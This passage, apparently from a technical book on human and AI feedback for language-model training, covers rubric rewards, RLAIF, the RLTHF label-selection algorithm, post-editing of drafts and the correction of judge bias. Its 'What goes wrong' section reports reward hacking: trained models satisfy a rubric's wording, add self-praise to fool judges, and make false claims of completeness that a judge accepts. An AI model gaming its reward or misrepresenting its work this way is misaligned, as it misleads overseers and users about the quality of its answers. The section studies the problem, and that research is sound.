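If 80% of the strong model's answers and 30% of the weak model's satisfy a criterion, e is 0.5. The pipeline keeps the draft rubric with the highest average e. A model then writes some deliberately bad answers and others meant to satisfy every criterion, and a reviewer model looks for faults that the rubric missed. After that, the pipeline drops any criterion whose e is below −0.10. The whole process relies on the assumption Ai2 made for Olmo 3, that the larger or newer model usually gives the better answer.

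### Does it matter who writes the criteria?

Gunjal and colleagues tested this most directly. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts with different sources of reward, then tested it on 1,000 others. Rubrics written by physicians led to a score of 34.8%. Rubrics that a model wrote with access to reference answers led to 35.9%, and those written without access led to 32.0%. Rewards from a judge with no rubric led to 23.9%.

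The near tie at the top suggests that an expert can write one good answer and leave the criteria to a model. The experts were still needed, because the synthetic rubrics drew on their knowledge through the reference answers. Those answers may matter less when a better model writes the rubrics. In a related test with slightly more training prompts, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a result of 34.2%, close to the physicians' result.

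Rezaei and colleagues found a clearer advantage for human-written rubrics. They trained a model of the same size on these and, separately, on rubrics that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote for the same prompts. Training on the human-written rubrics gave better results on seven of nine measures. On AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, it scored 46.4% against 39.5%, but the lead disappeared after correcting for length, so longer answers probably explain much of it. The lead on held-out prompts is also partly expected because those answers were scored with human-written rubrics.

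The largest gap between human-written and model-written rubrics comes from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tests models as judges on 1,147 pairs of responses in which the worse one often looks more impressive. Judges agreed with the human preference in 47% to 60% of cases when they wrote their own rubrics, and in 73% to 85% when they used human-written ones. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75% with only two human-written criteria per pair, but stayed at about 57% even when it sampled up to 32 of its own rubrics. The benchmark overstates the gap for ordinary prompts because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs likely to mislead a judge.

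| Study and measure | Human-written | Synthetic, with expert answers | Fully synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues: HealthBench after training | 34.8% | 35.9% | 32.0% |
| Rezaei and colleagues: general prompts, rubric score after training | 61.0% | – | 58.8% |
| Rezaei and colleagues: expert prompts, rubric score after training | 39.2% | – | 37.1% |
| Rezaei and colleagues: AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 28.0% | – | 28.2% |
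| Zhang and colleagues: accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro as judge | 82.5% | – | 60.4% |

Newer synthetic rubrics still differ from expert ones. Tkachenko and colleagues used both kinds to rank eight models' answers to each task, and the average correlation between the rankings was 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how closely two experts' rubrics would agree. The team left out one benchmark's chemistry section because the experts' criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision. They trained a model on their own rubrics and on a rival synthetic set, but not on expert rubrics.

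They still recommend that experts always review generated rubrics. They work at Handshake AI, which sells expert data, as does Scale AI, which produced the studies by Gunjal and Rezaei. The near tie on HealthBench is somewhat more believable because, unlike the recommendation, it doesn't favor that business. The current evidence suggests that some expert input helps, but that an expert need not write the whole rubric. The two direct training comparisons used small models and rubric writers that are now far behind the best, so the gap may have narrowed since.

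### What goes wrong

Some model-written criteria test for the wrong things. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who wants code to convert every possible SQL database query into a query for MongoDB, a different kind of database. This is unrealistic, and the human-written rubric gives credit for admitting it and handling a stated subset. The model-written rubric instead checks for particular programming libraries and a complete solution. With that rubric, the judge rejected the honest response and accepted one that falsely claimed to handle every query. A rubric can also check too little. In an example from *RubricArmor* (2026), the generated rubric checks only whether the response names the right capital, so a response that adds a false statement still gets full marks.

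Models also learn to satisfy the wording of a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, then had three leading models check the judge's decisions. They looked at criteria that the judge had only just begun to count as met. In the medical run with the weaker judge, the share of these that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

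In a third of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion had two parts and the response met only one. Writing a separate criterion for each part should help with these cases, but not with faults that no criterion covers. Even with the stronger judge, the trained model did better in evaluations that used the rubric, while the original did better in evaluations of overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The near tie on HealthBench is also weaker evidence, because Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as their judge, and its errors could hide a real difference between the rubrics.

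Rezaei and colleagues try to catch such faults as they appear. For example, a response may praise itself by announcing that the advice to follow is the most relevant, which often fools a judge. At each training step, another model compares eight pairs of responses, each with one from the current model and one from an earlier version, and turns the differences into new criteria. Adding these criteria to the human-written rubrics raised the AlpacaEval result from 46.4% to 55.0%, and from 28.0% to 30.4% after correcting for length. *EvoRubrics* (2026) also trains the rubric writer alongside the model it scores.

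Errors in a seed spread to whatever a model makes from it. One science question in Gunjal and colleagues' data contains the word "immulcifiers", presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers". The model that wrote the rubric copied it into a criterion worth 4 of the 24 positive points. A judge can probably still interpret the misspelling correctly, but a wrong number would do more damage. In the bicarbonate rubric, two criteria worth 8 of the 22 points repeat figures from the reference answer. If that answer had recommended 1,500 mEq instead of 150, the judge would have penalised every response that gave a safe dose.

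The same can happen with example tasks. If a developer shows the generating model three of 175 seed tasks at random in each request, a flawed one will appear in about 1.7% of requests and could affect nearly 900 of 52,000 examples. A mistaken preference comparison enters the data only once. But a written error is easier to find and correct, because anyone can read the criterion, while a bad preference label looks like any other.

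### What a comparison adds to a rule

A person who writes a rule can require something that no existing response does. In the database example, the human annotators wrote their criteria after seeing only the request. If both responses had claimed to handle every query, a comparison could have shown only which misleading answer someone disliked less. The rule also includes a reason, so a judge can apply it to responses that its author never saw.

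A person who compares answers can react to things that nobody thought to write down. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the only criterion is that the response mentions limewater turning milky. Two responses meet it and get full marks, but one adds an irrelevant detail about solubility. A reader could prefer the response without that detail even if no rule penalizes irrelevant details.

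Comparisons also show how much each criterion matters, which people find hard to state as a number. Suppose a person scores answers on accuracy and clarity, with weights a and c that add up to 1. In one pair, the first answer scores one point higher on accuracy and the second scores one point higher on clarity. If the person prefers the first, a is greater than c and therefore above 1/2. In another pair, the first answer is again one point higher on accuracy, but the second is two points higher on clarity, and the person prefers the second. Then 2c is greater than a, so a is below 2/3, and the two choices together place a between 1/2 and 2/3.

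*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests this approach on 80 evaluators, using up to eight comparisons from each. The method can also show that no set of weights fits all of a person's choices. The person may have been inconsistent or cared about something the criteria leave out.

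## Choosing which comparisons people still make

Human comparisons cost far more than AI labels, so developers have to choose which ones to buy. The choice depends first on how well AI labels work by themselves.

### AI labels in place of human ones

In the best-known early test, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), Google researchers trained a small PaLM 2 model on human preferences and, separately, on preferences from a larger PaLM 2 model. The larger model judged every pair in both orders to offset any bias toward the first or second response. Human evaluators then compared each trained version's responses with those of the model before preference training. For summaries of Reddit posts, they preferred the version trained on AI labels 71% of the time and the one trained on human labels 73%. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. They rated 88% of responses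 harmless after training on AI labels, compared with 76% after training on human labels.

People did the grading, so a fault shared by the labelling judge and the grading judge cannot explain the result. The AI judge agreed with human labels on 78% of summary pairs, while people in the same dataset agreed with one another on 73% to 77%. The 78% figure is weaker support than it looks, because Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on pairs where the annotators had been very confident. On helpfulness, the judge's best agreement was 69%.

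Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, questioned how much the AI comparisons had contributed. Many open models at the time first imitated answers from GPT-3.5 and then learned from the preferences of GPT-4, a much stronger model. The second step often raised win rates by more than 10 percentage points. But models that only imitated GPT-4's answers did as well or better, so access to a better model accounted for much of the benefit. Sharma and colleagues warn against extending this conclusion to human feedback, because people find it much easier to compare answers than to write them.

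Results with newer judges depend on the task and on how people do the labelling. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) added preference pairs to a reward model's training set after either language models or people had checked them. The pairs checked by models raised the average score by 0.1 points, and those checked by people raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points, while annotators who also had written guidance for each pair, search engines and AI assistants added 3.2. The human advantage in this pipeline therefore came mostly from annotators who had these extra resources.

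People's reactions to advertising are harder for a model to guess. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared chatbot answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. The dataset contains 18,576 judgments, from six questions about each of six pairs of positions in 258 conversations, both with and without a "sponsored" label. Eight leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, predicted whether the annotator had chosen A, B or a tie. They were right 44% to 48% of the time for labelled advertisements and 46% to 50% for unlabelled ones.

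Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, started as the worst judge, with accuracies of 40% and 37%. After training on some of the human comparisons, it reached 51% and 56% on conversations it had not seen, better than any of the eight or their majority vote. The leading models tended to prefer advertisements at the end of the answer, whether or not they were labelled. People preferred labelled advertisements at the end and unlabelled ones late in the answer but before the end. Even the trained judge was wrong almost half the time, and Ai and colleagues don't estimate how well one person could predict another's choice. Some of the judge's improvement may come from learning how often these annotators declared a tie.

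A judge does much better with a description of what the person wants. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model with a rubric for each user agreed with human evaluators on 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. These pairs were easy, since the evaluators scored the better responses 0.97 out of 1 on average and the worse ones 0.12.

Lambert notes that no study has established the right balance between human and AI labels across all domains. The more recent work he cites supports sending the hard comparisons to people and most of the rest to a model. This requires a way to identify the hard comparisons before anyone has labelled them.

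### The RLTHF algorithm

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for AI labels that conflict with the general pattern of the other AI labels. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. The algorithm has six steps:

1. An AI judge labels every pair, using a description of the task and the user's criteria.
2. The developers train a reward model on those labels.
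3. For each pair, they calculate the gap r(AI's choice) − r(AI's rejected response) and sort the pairs from the largest gap to the smallest.
4. They keep the AI labels with large positive gaps and reverse those with large negative gaps.
5. People label pairs from the doubtful region.
6. The developers train a new reward model on the human labels and the trusted AI labels, then return to step 3.

A reward model can contradict its own training data because its scores have to fit thousands of labels at once. If the judge usually prefers accurate summaries but picks an inaccurate one in a few pairs, the reward model will probably learn to favour accuracy and give those few choices low scores. A gap of −3 means the reward model gives the AI's choice only a 5% chance of being the preferred response.

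The gaps, plotted in order, fall steeply, level off, then fall steeply again. The "elbow" is where the first steep fall ends, and most labels before it are correct. The "knee" is where the second begins, and labels after it are much less reliable. The "reflection point" is where the gap is the negative of the elbow's, so if the elbow is at +3, the reflection point is at −3. Beyond it, the reward model scores the AI's choice below the alternative by about as much as it scores choices before the elbow above theirs, so the algorithm reverses the label without human review. People start labelling at the reflection point and work back towards the knee.

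Two settings control the next training set. The back-off ratio determines how far before the knee developers stop trusting AI labels. The amplification ratio, usually four, is the number of times each human label appears in it, so that a few corrections can outweigh many AI labels.

### A budget of 600 labels

Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons and can pay for 600 human labels. An AI judge labels all the pairs and gets 75% right. Xu and colleagues found that it was more efficient to work on a random quarter of the data, so the developer takes 2,500 pairs, with about 625 wrong labels, and plans six rounds of 100 human labels each. The first round might look like this:

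| Rank among 2,500 pairs | Gap | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Above 3 | Keep the AI label |
| 501–2,000 | 3 to 0.5 | Keep the labels down to rank 800 for training |
| 2,001–2,450 | 0.5 to −3 | People label the last 100 |
| 2,451–2,500 | Below −3 | Reverse the AI label |

If the AI was wrong on 60 of the 100 pairs that people label, they correct 60 errors. They would correct about 25 by labelling 100 random pairs. Each human label then appears four times in the next training set, giving 400 entries alongside the 800 trusted AI labels. The new reward model sorts the pairs differently, so people label 100 other doubtful pairs in the next round.

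After six rounds, the final reward model labels all 10,000 pairs. About 1,040 labels would be wrong at the 89.6% accuracy that Xu and colleagues report for one of their datasets. If the developer had instead had people label 600 random pairs and kept the AI's choices for the rest, about 2,350 would be wrong. The 600 human labels would cost $600 to $6,000 at Lambert's prices, compared with $10,000 to $100,000 for having people label all 10,000 pairs.

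### Results and the labels behind them

Xu and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, a set of 161,000 comparisons of helpful and harmless responses, and on TL;DR, a set of 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. On HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from GPT-4o's initial 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the data. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. Xu and colleagues describe these results as equal to full human annotation.

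Both the human labels and the filtering were necessary. In a test on HH-RLHF that started with the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Accuracy reached only 75.7% without human labels, and 75.8% with human labels but no back-off or amplification.

Xu and colleagues next tested whether better labels produced a better chat model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on each set of labels, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won. With about 4,000 test prompts per dataset, differences of less than about two percentage points could be due to chance.

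| Labels used in training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| Original human labels | 51.0 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o, with random human labels | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| Human labels after correction | 55.7 | 60.2 |
| RLTHF | 58.1 | 62.3 |

The method did better than full human labelling, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its removal of noisy pairs. However, they hired no new annotators. When the algorithm selected a pair for human labelling, they used a corrected version of the label already in the dataset. To make the corrections, they had trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed those that conflicted with its predictions, 25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They then treated the corrected labels as the truth, which changes how the result should be read.

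By that standard, the original annotators were correct about 75% and 80% of the time, hardly better than GPT-4o. New annotators of the same quality would have corrected far fewer of its mistakes. The correction also used every human label in the dataset, so the 6% and 7% figures leave out most of the human work. The experiment is good evidence that the ranking finds doubtful labels, but a developer with ordinary annotators should expect to need more than 6%. The table is also consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding, since GPT-4o's labels did about as well as the original human ones.

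### Other selection rules

Uncertainty sampling sends people the pairs for which the reward model's prediction is least certain. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selects pairs whose two scores are almost equal. If the model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, the person's answer provides one bit of information, compared with about 0.29 bits on average if it gives one response a 95% chance. This calculation assumes that the person's answer is reliable, but two responses may have similar scores because people also disagree about which is better.

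The same difficulty arises when developers select pairs on which AI judges disagree. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) had four people compare corrections of ungrammatical text, using 50 pairs on which three AI judges agreed and 50 on which they split two to one. The people also agreed with one another more often on the first group. Disagreement between judges can therefore identify hard pairs, but a single human label on such a pair may not reliably show which output is better, so a developer may need to pay for several.

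Liu and colleagues instead start from the reward model's known mistakes. They test the model on pairs that people have labelled, then retrieve similar unlabelled pairs. For each labelled pair, they retrieve eight new pairs if the model gives the human choice a probability p of 0.5 or less, and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p is higher. A p of 0.7 leads to three new pairs, and a p of 0.9 to one. AI judges then label the new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. Including the examples raised the reward model's score by 0.9 points over AI labelling without them.

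Careful selection doesn't always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that it gave little or no advantage over random choice when training models of up to 7 billion parameters on their own fresh responses. The selection rule picked prompts on which the model's answers were most uncertain, then the pairs of answers that the model scored furthest apart. Each cycle took about 20 times as long as with random selection. The rule did protect one weak model, Gemma-2B, from occasional collapses in its general abilities. By contrast, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that its selection methods produced clearly better reward models and chat models than fixed rules did.

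Oh and colleagues and Xu and colleagues probably got different results because they had different starting points. Oh and colleagues began with unlabelled pairs, so every label added information. Xu and colleagues began with labels that were already about 75% correct, so most random checks only confirmed the AI's label. Oh and colleagues also used AI labels, which are so cheap that extra computing is hard to justify. The extra computing could be worthwhile if it saved human labels, but noise in people's answers might cancel the benefit. When *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used real crowd labels for simulated control tasks, no selection method beat its random version.

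### Errors made with confidence

Any rule that selects uncertain comparisons for human review can miss an error that the judge makes consistently, such as a bias toward length. In RLTHF, the reward model learns this bias from the AI labels, so the wrong choices get large positive reward gaps and fall before the elbow. The algorithm keeps them and trains the next reward model on them, and no person checks them.

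A second AI judge may not catch the first one's confident errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary AI judges with Jev and Perplexity's Decider, two models that return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. On Jev's most confident errors, the ordinary judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Some of these apparent errors may reflect unstated conventions among the human raters, but a judge would still need human labels to learn them.

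The remedy is to have people label some randomly chosen pairs, including pairs on which every judge agrees. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a statistical correction based on such labels in a case where all the judges fail on the same items, about 8% of the total. The estimates remain valid because they depend on the random human checks, not on the judges' accuracy.

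In RLTHF, people check some of the most trusted labels, but these checks cover less than 0.1% of the data. In the example of 10,000 pairs, that is fewer than ten. If 8% of the trusted labels were wrong, a sample of ten would contain no errors 43% of the time, while a sample of 100 would contain about eight. The developer could pay for 100 random labels by skipping the sixth round of targeted ones. That might reduce accuracy only slightly, since in Xu and colleagues' test with GPT-4o mini the fifth round added only 0.1 points on HH-RLHF and 0.4 on TL;DR.

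## People editing model drafts

Post-editing, a term from translation, means that a model writes a draft, a person corrects it, and the developer stores both versions. An editor can remove a mistake that two responses share, which an annotator who only compares them cannot do. Editing also helps when neither response is clearly better. As Meta collected over a million comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023), the share of near-ties rose sharply because the improving model gave annotators two good responses to choose between.

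### What one edit provides

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot when a refund will arrive. The model drafts "Your refund will arrive within three days." An employee who knows the policy changes this to "Your refund will arrive within ten working days." The developer can use the edit in several ways:

- as a demonstration, in which the model learns to imitate the corrected answer
- as a preference pair, with the corrected answer chosen and the draft rejected
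- as an error label on the word "three", with the rest of the sentence presumed acceptable
- as an example for an editing model, which receives the question and the draft and learns to produce the correction
- as a cost, since one replaced word and one added word make an edit distance of 2, or 0.29 per word of the draft, which training can try to reduce

The demonstration and the preference pair teach different things. Imitation raises the probability of every word in the corrected sentence, including the five opening words it shares with the draft. Direct preference optimisation instead works on the difference

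log p(edited) − log p(draft),

measured relative to the model's starting point. The five shared words contribute equally to both terms and cancel, so the training signal falls on what follows them. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) found the same contrast in translation. Fine-tuning on edited translations also made the raw machine drafts more likely, although the model had never seen them, and hardly changed which version it preferred. Preference training widened the gap between the two and improved translation scores.

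### Edits in Llama 3 and HelpSteer3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a process in which Meta's annotators could improve the response they had chosen. Some prompts then had three responses, ranked edited over chosen over rejected, which gave the reward model three pairs to learn from instead of one. Annotators could rewrite the response themselves or tell the model what to change, so the model wrote some of the "edited" text.

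When Llama 3 was learning to use tools such as a search engine, annotators corrected one of the two candidate messages if both had major problems. The conversation then continued from the corrected message, because just choosing the less bad one would have carried its mistake into every later step.

HelpSteer3, the NVIDIA dataset whose comparisons trained Nano's judge, also contains written feedback and edits. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected both from more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. Three to five people criticised each response in a few sentences. NVIDIA kept the three criticisms that agreed most and gave them to a different annotator, who edited the response to address them. It left out responses that most critics had rated perfect and those so poor that an editor would have had to start again. This produced 14,461 edited responses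 and feedback on 81,642 responses.

Some editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. NVIDIA had annotators redo these edits and kept both versions, which produced 3,274 pairs of bad and good edits. The bad edits shortened the response by 122 characters on average, while the good ones lengthened it by 33. Wang and colleagues suggest that editors found it easier to delete than to write.

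They then trained one 70-billion-parameter model to write feedback and another to edit. After training to imitate the human edits, the editing model still returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, even when the feedback identified a clear fault. Human editors keep most of a draft's words, so a model that copies the whole draft gets most words right. To fix this, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to score good edits above bad ones and unedited copies. Reinforcement learning with that reward model stopped the copying.

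The two models raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 62.4 to 74.8 on Arena-Hard, which an AI judge grades. A stronger NVIDIA model rose only from 85.0 to 87.0, which is within the margin of error. Generating many drafts and criticisms and keeping the best result raised its score to 92.7. When the same NVIDIA model criticised and edited its own answers without special training, it scored 84.6, so the human data contributed something on hard prompts. In a small check, human evaluators preferred the edited answer on 16 prompts and the original on 7, with 21 ties. This result is less conclusive, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

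Wang and colleagues also used the full system to answer about 22,000 prompts and fine-tuned other models on the answers. Llama 3.3 70B then scored 88.8 without any editing. Much of that gain probably came from the stronger NVIDIA model that wrote the drafts. Still, about 14,000 human edits influenced the training set, even though models wrote all its answers.

### Learning from users' own edits

When users already correct drafts for their own purposes, a developer can learn from those edits without paying editors. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, proposed a framework for doing this, PRELUDE, and an algorithm for it, CIPHER. If a user turns the summary of an encyclopedia article into bullet points, for example, CIPHER has a language model describe the preference behind the edit and stores the description with the article.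 For each new document, it retrieves the descriptions stored with up to five similar earlier documents, merges them and adds the result to the prompt. This does not change the model's parameters, and the user can read and correct the inferred preferences.

Over 200 tasks, CIPHER reduced the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with no learning. Methods that inferred a single preference for all documents increased the editing that summaries needed by at least a fifth over the same baseline, because a style that suits a film review may not suit news for children. GPT-4 simulated the user in these tests. Three people also checked summaries. They left 60% of CIPHER's unchanged, compared with 77% of those from a model that was given the right preference, but they were applying preferences that Gao and colleagues had assigned to them.

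Later systems use edits more selectively or use other evidence of preferences. *DoubleAgents* (2025) turns a user's changes to plans and emails into short written descriptions. For emails, it learns only from changes to format and style, such as replacing "Best regards" with "Thanks". *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) infers preferences from text the user wrote, so it doesn't rely on a model's draft.

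With enough edits, a developer can train the model itself on them. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of doing this with two kinds of simulated user. A thorough user applies every preference in each edit, while a partial user applies only some. The table shows how much a thorough user later edited the trained model's responses, measured as edit distance per word of the draft, where lower is better.

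| Training | Summaries, thorough user's edits | Summaries, partial user's edits | Emails, thorough user's edits | Emails, partial user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferring edits to drafts | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Training a model to imitate edited text works well when that text is close to what the user wants. If users fix only one or two things at a time, the model learns to produce half-corrected text. Preference training only needs each edit to bring the text closer to what the user wants, which explains why it worked better for the user who made partial edits. But it failed badly on the thorough user's summaries, and the models it produced tended to repeat themselves.

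Real people edit less predictably than simulated ones. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tried simplified methods of this kind with GPT-4o as the user and then with 30 people, who revised ten summaries for children or busy managers. A single example reduced the editing when GPT-4o was the user, but putting people's earlier edits in the prompt brought no significant improvement. A running list of inferred preferences seemed to help, but the participants in that group had mostly cut sentences, and Gröner and Chiou don't trust the result.

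GPT-4o rewrote more thoroughly and consistently than people did, which made its preferences easier to infer. Its versions for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's. The human sample was small, partly because Gröner and Chiou excluded participants who rushed or left the first summary unchanged. Their methods also lacked CIPHER's search for similar documents. The study still gives good reason to doubt reductions in editing measured only on simulated users, but these limits mean it doesn't refute CIPHER.

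### Professional writers editing AI prose

For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu hired 18 writers with formal training in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. About three quarters of the paragraphs were fiction, and the rest were travel and food writing, personal essays and advice. The prompt had told the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language. The writers still made 8,035 edits, nearly eight per paragraph of about 200 words.

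The researchers first asked eight writers to edit 200 paragraphs and name the problems in their own words. They then grouped the 50 or so names into seven categories of faults.

| Fault | Share of edits | Example of a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice or phrasing | 28% | "Seemed to hover" becomes "hovered" |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% | A long sentence about a drunken friend becomes several short ones |
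| Unnecessary or repeated explanation | 18% | An expressway is no longer "a concrete behemoth" and just casts a long shadow |
| Cliché | 17% | The writer removes a feeling that settles "like a heavy blanket" |
| Overwrought prose, lack of detail and inconsistent tenses, combined | 17% | "Began to drift" becomes "drifted" |

The three models had similar faults in similar proportions, and the writers rated their prose about equally. The writers didn't always agree on what to change. When three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, the passages they marked overlapped by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by only 0.23 when the category had to match too. Each writer received $100 for 25 paragraphs, which usually took three hours, so each paragraph cost about $4 and took about seven minutes. The $4 is within Lambert's range for a single human comparison, although his estimate may include a vendor's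 overheads.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then had each model find and rewrite the faults in its own paragraphs, using the writers' edits as examples. Twelve of the writers ranked the original, the writer's version and the automatic version of 200 paragraphs they hadn't seen before, without knowing which was which. Over 600 rankings, the writers' versions had an average rank of 1.5, the automatic ones 2.0 and the originals 2.5. Automatic editing improved the prose but did not match the writers, whose versions came first 65% of the time. (One sentence in the study states that it "does match" them, but the rankings and the conclusion contradict this, so the word "not" is probably missing.)

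The automatic versions ranked no higher when the models were given the passages that writers had marked, which suggests that the models had more trouble rewriting than finding faults. They were good at simplifying ornate sentences but poor at adding detail. In one paragraph, a thumping noise at night irritates a character, who then grows strangely calm. The writer added that somebody else must also be awake, while the model added that the thumping was almost hypnotic. Newer models may do better, especially if developers train them on all the edits instead of showing them a few examples.

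### What translation has shown

Translators have long corrected machine drafts to save time. *Post-editese* (2019) cites numerous studies that found notable gains in productivity over translating from scratch. But the saving depends on the language. In *DivEMT* (2022), translators corrected drafts from the same system in six languages. They changed the Ukrainian drafts most, the Vietnamese, Arabic and Turkish ones less, and the Dutch and Italian ones least. Automatic quality scores predicted this effort poorly, so a developer would have to time translators on a sample to know how much time correcting drafts saves.

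The draft also influences the translator, and *Post-editese* argues that the edited text should therefore carry traces of the machine system. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) measured these traces in 24,220 passages translated from English into Hindi at Amazon. They compared each edited passage with the old system's draft that the translator had corrected and with a newer model's translation that the translator had never seen. The edited text was closer to the old draft in 55.3% of cases and to the newer translation in 23.7%, with the rest tied. The two systems' styles may explain part of the difference, and translations written from scratch would have made a cleaner comparison.

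These traces make old edits poor training examples for a better model. The newer model, GPT-OSS-120B, already produced translations that were better than the edited text in most respects, though the edited text still had better style and fluency. Training the model to imitate the edited text raised the share of passages that passed all seven quality checks by only 1.8 percentage points.

Dhaipule and colleagues instead trained the model to make both the edit and the old draft less likely, but the draft more so, and penalized it if its own original translation also became less likely. This raised the share by 14.9 points according to an AI judge and 13.8 according to professional translators, but reduced accuracy somewhat. The old edits were still useful for showing what to improve, though not as text to copy.

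The old edits would also have been a misleading test. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference. With the old edits as the reference, the imitating model gained 8.4 BLEU points, while the model that the professional translators had found much improved scored below the untrained one.

### What editors leave in place

Anchoring is the tendency of a starting point to pull later judgments towards it. Gröner and Chiou take up Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' earlier criticism of PRELUDE, that a ready-made summary primes people to settle for an acceptable version instead of the one they would have preferred.

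Suppose a model drafts a briefing on a proposed bypass. The draft opens with the time drivers would save, lists three benefits and leaves out the households that would lose their homes. An editor corrects a wrong cost and deletes a cliché because both are visible on the page. The editor would have to imagine a different briefing to notice the missing households, and discard most of the draft to write from the residents' viewpoint. The structure and the omission then count as acceptable in the stored pair of draft and edited version because nobody changed them.

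The writers' edits are consistent with this. About 74% replaced text, 18% deleted it and only 8% inserted something substantial, although insertions may be rare because AI prose is already too long. HelpSteer3's figures can't show how editors deal with the worst structural problems, because NVIDIA left out drafts that needed a complete rewrite. HelpSteer3 also separated critics from editors, which may reduce anchoring because a critic can point out an omission without having to repair it. However, critics read the draft too, so they may also be anchored by it.

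Misra and colleagues provide a way to express the harm from anchoring. Their theory assumes that an editor has at least some probability γ of producing the ideal response, whatever the draft. Together with their other assumptions, this means that one round of editing leaves at most 1 − γ of the gap between the model's responses and the ideal ones. If γ is 0.3, at most 70% of the gap remains after one round and 49% after two. But if editors never reorganise a badly structured draft, γ is zero for that draft and the guarantee no longer holds, however many people edit it.

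### Editing, comparing or writing from nothing

Editing is better than comparison when the best available response has a fault that a person can fix in place, or when a mistake would spoil later steps. However, unlike comparison, editing requires someone who can write the correction. Comparison also has an advantage when the responses are organised differently, because the annotator can choose a whole structure with no extra effort.

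Having people write from scratch costs more than having them edit drafts, but it is worth it when the drafts share a structure, viewpoint or style that the developer wants to change. The writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study might have produced better paragraphs without a draft, but the study didn't test this. The writers also didn't rank the edited paragraphs against the published ones that the instructions were based on.

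Text that people write unaided is also useful for tests and reference answers, because edited text is not independent of the model that drafted it. If editors caught 44% of errors, like the experts in *EduPanel*, drafts with 100 errors would contain 56 after correction. A model that repeated those errors would match the reference and appear to be right. Adding editors would help less than it seems, since the same draft may lead them to overlook the same errors. Developers can limit the problem by recording which model wrote each draft and keeping edited text separate from unaided text, provided that annotators don't secretly use AI to write the latter.

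## Correcting AI judges with human labels

A developer can correct an AI judge's cheap verdicts by measuring its average error on a human-labelled calibration set and subtracting it. A few hundred human labels are enough, but the judge's thousands of verdicts usually replace a much smaller number of human labels.

### Order, length and self-preference

According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), early research found that AI judges agreed well with people but favoured responses in a certain position, long responses and their own output. Position bias is the easiest to correct. If a judge picks the first of two equally good responses 60% of the time, a model whose responses always come first gains 10 percentage points. When the developer randomises the order, the model gains 10 points in half the pairs and loses 10 in the other half, so its average is right, although single verdicts remain unreliable.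 Judges also vary by chance. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini reversed 8% of its verdicts at a setting that lets its output vary.

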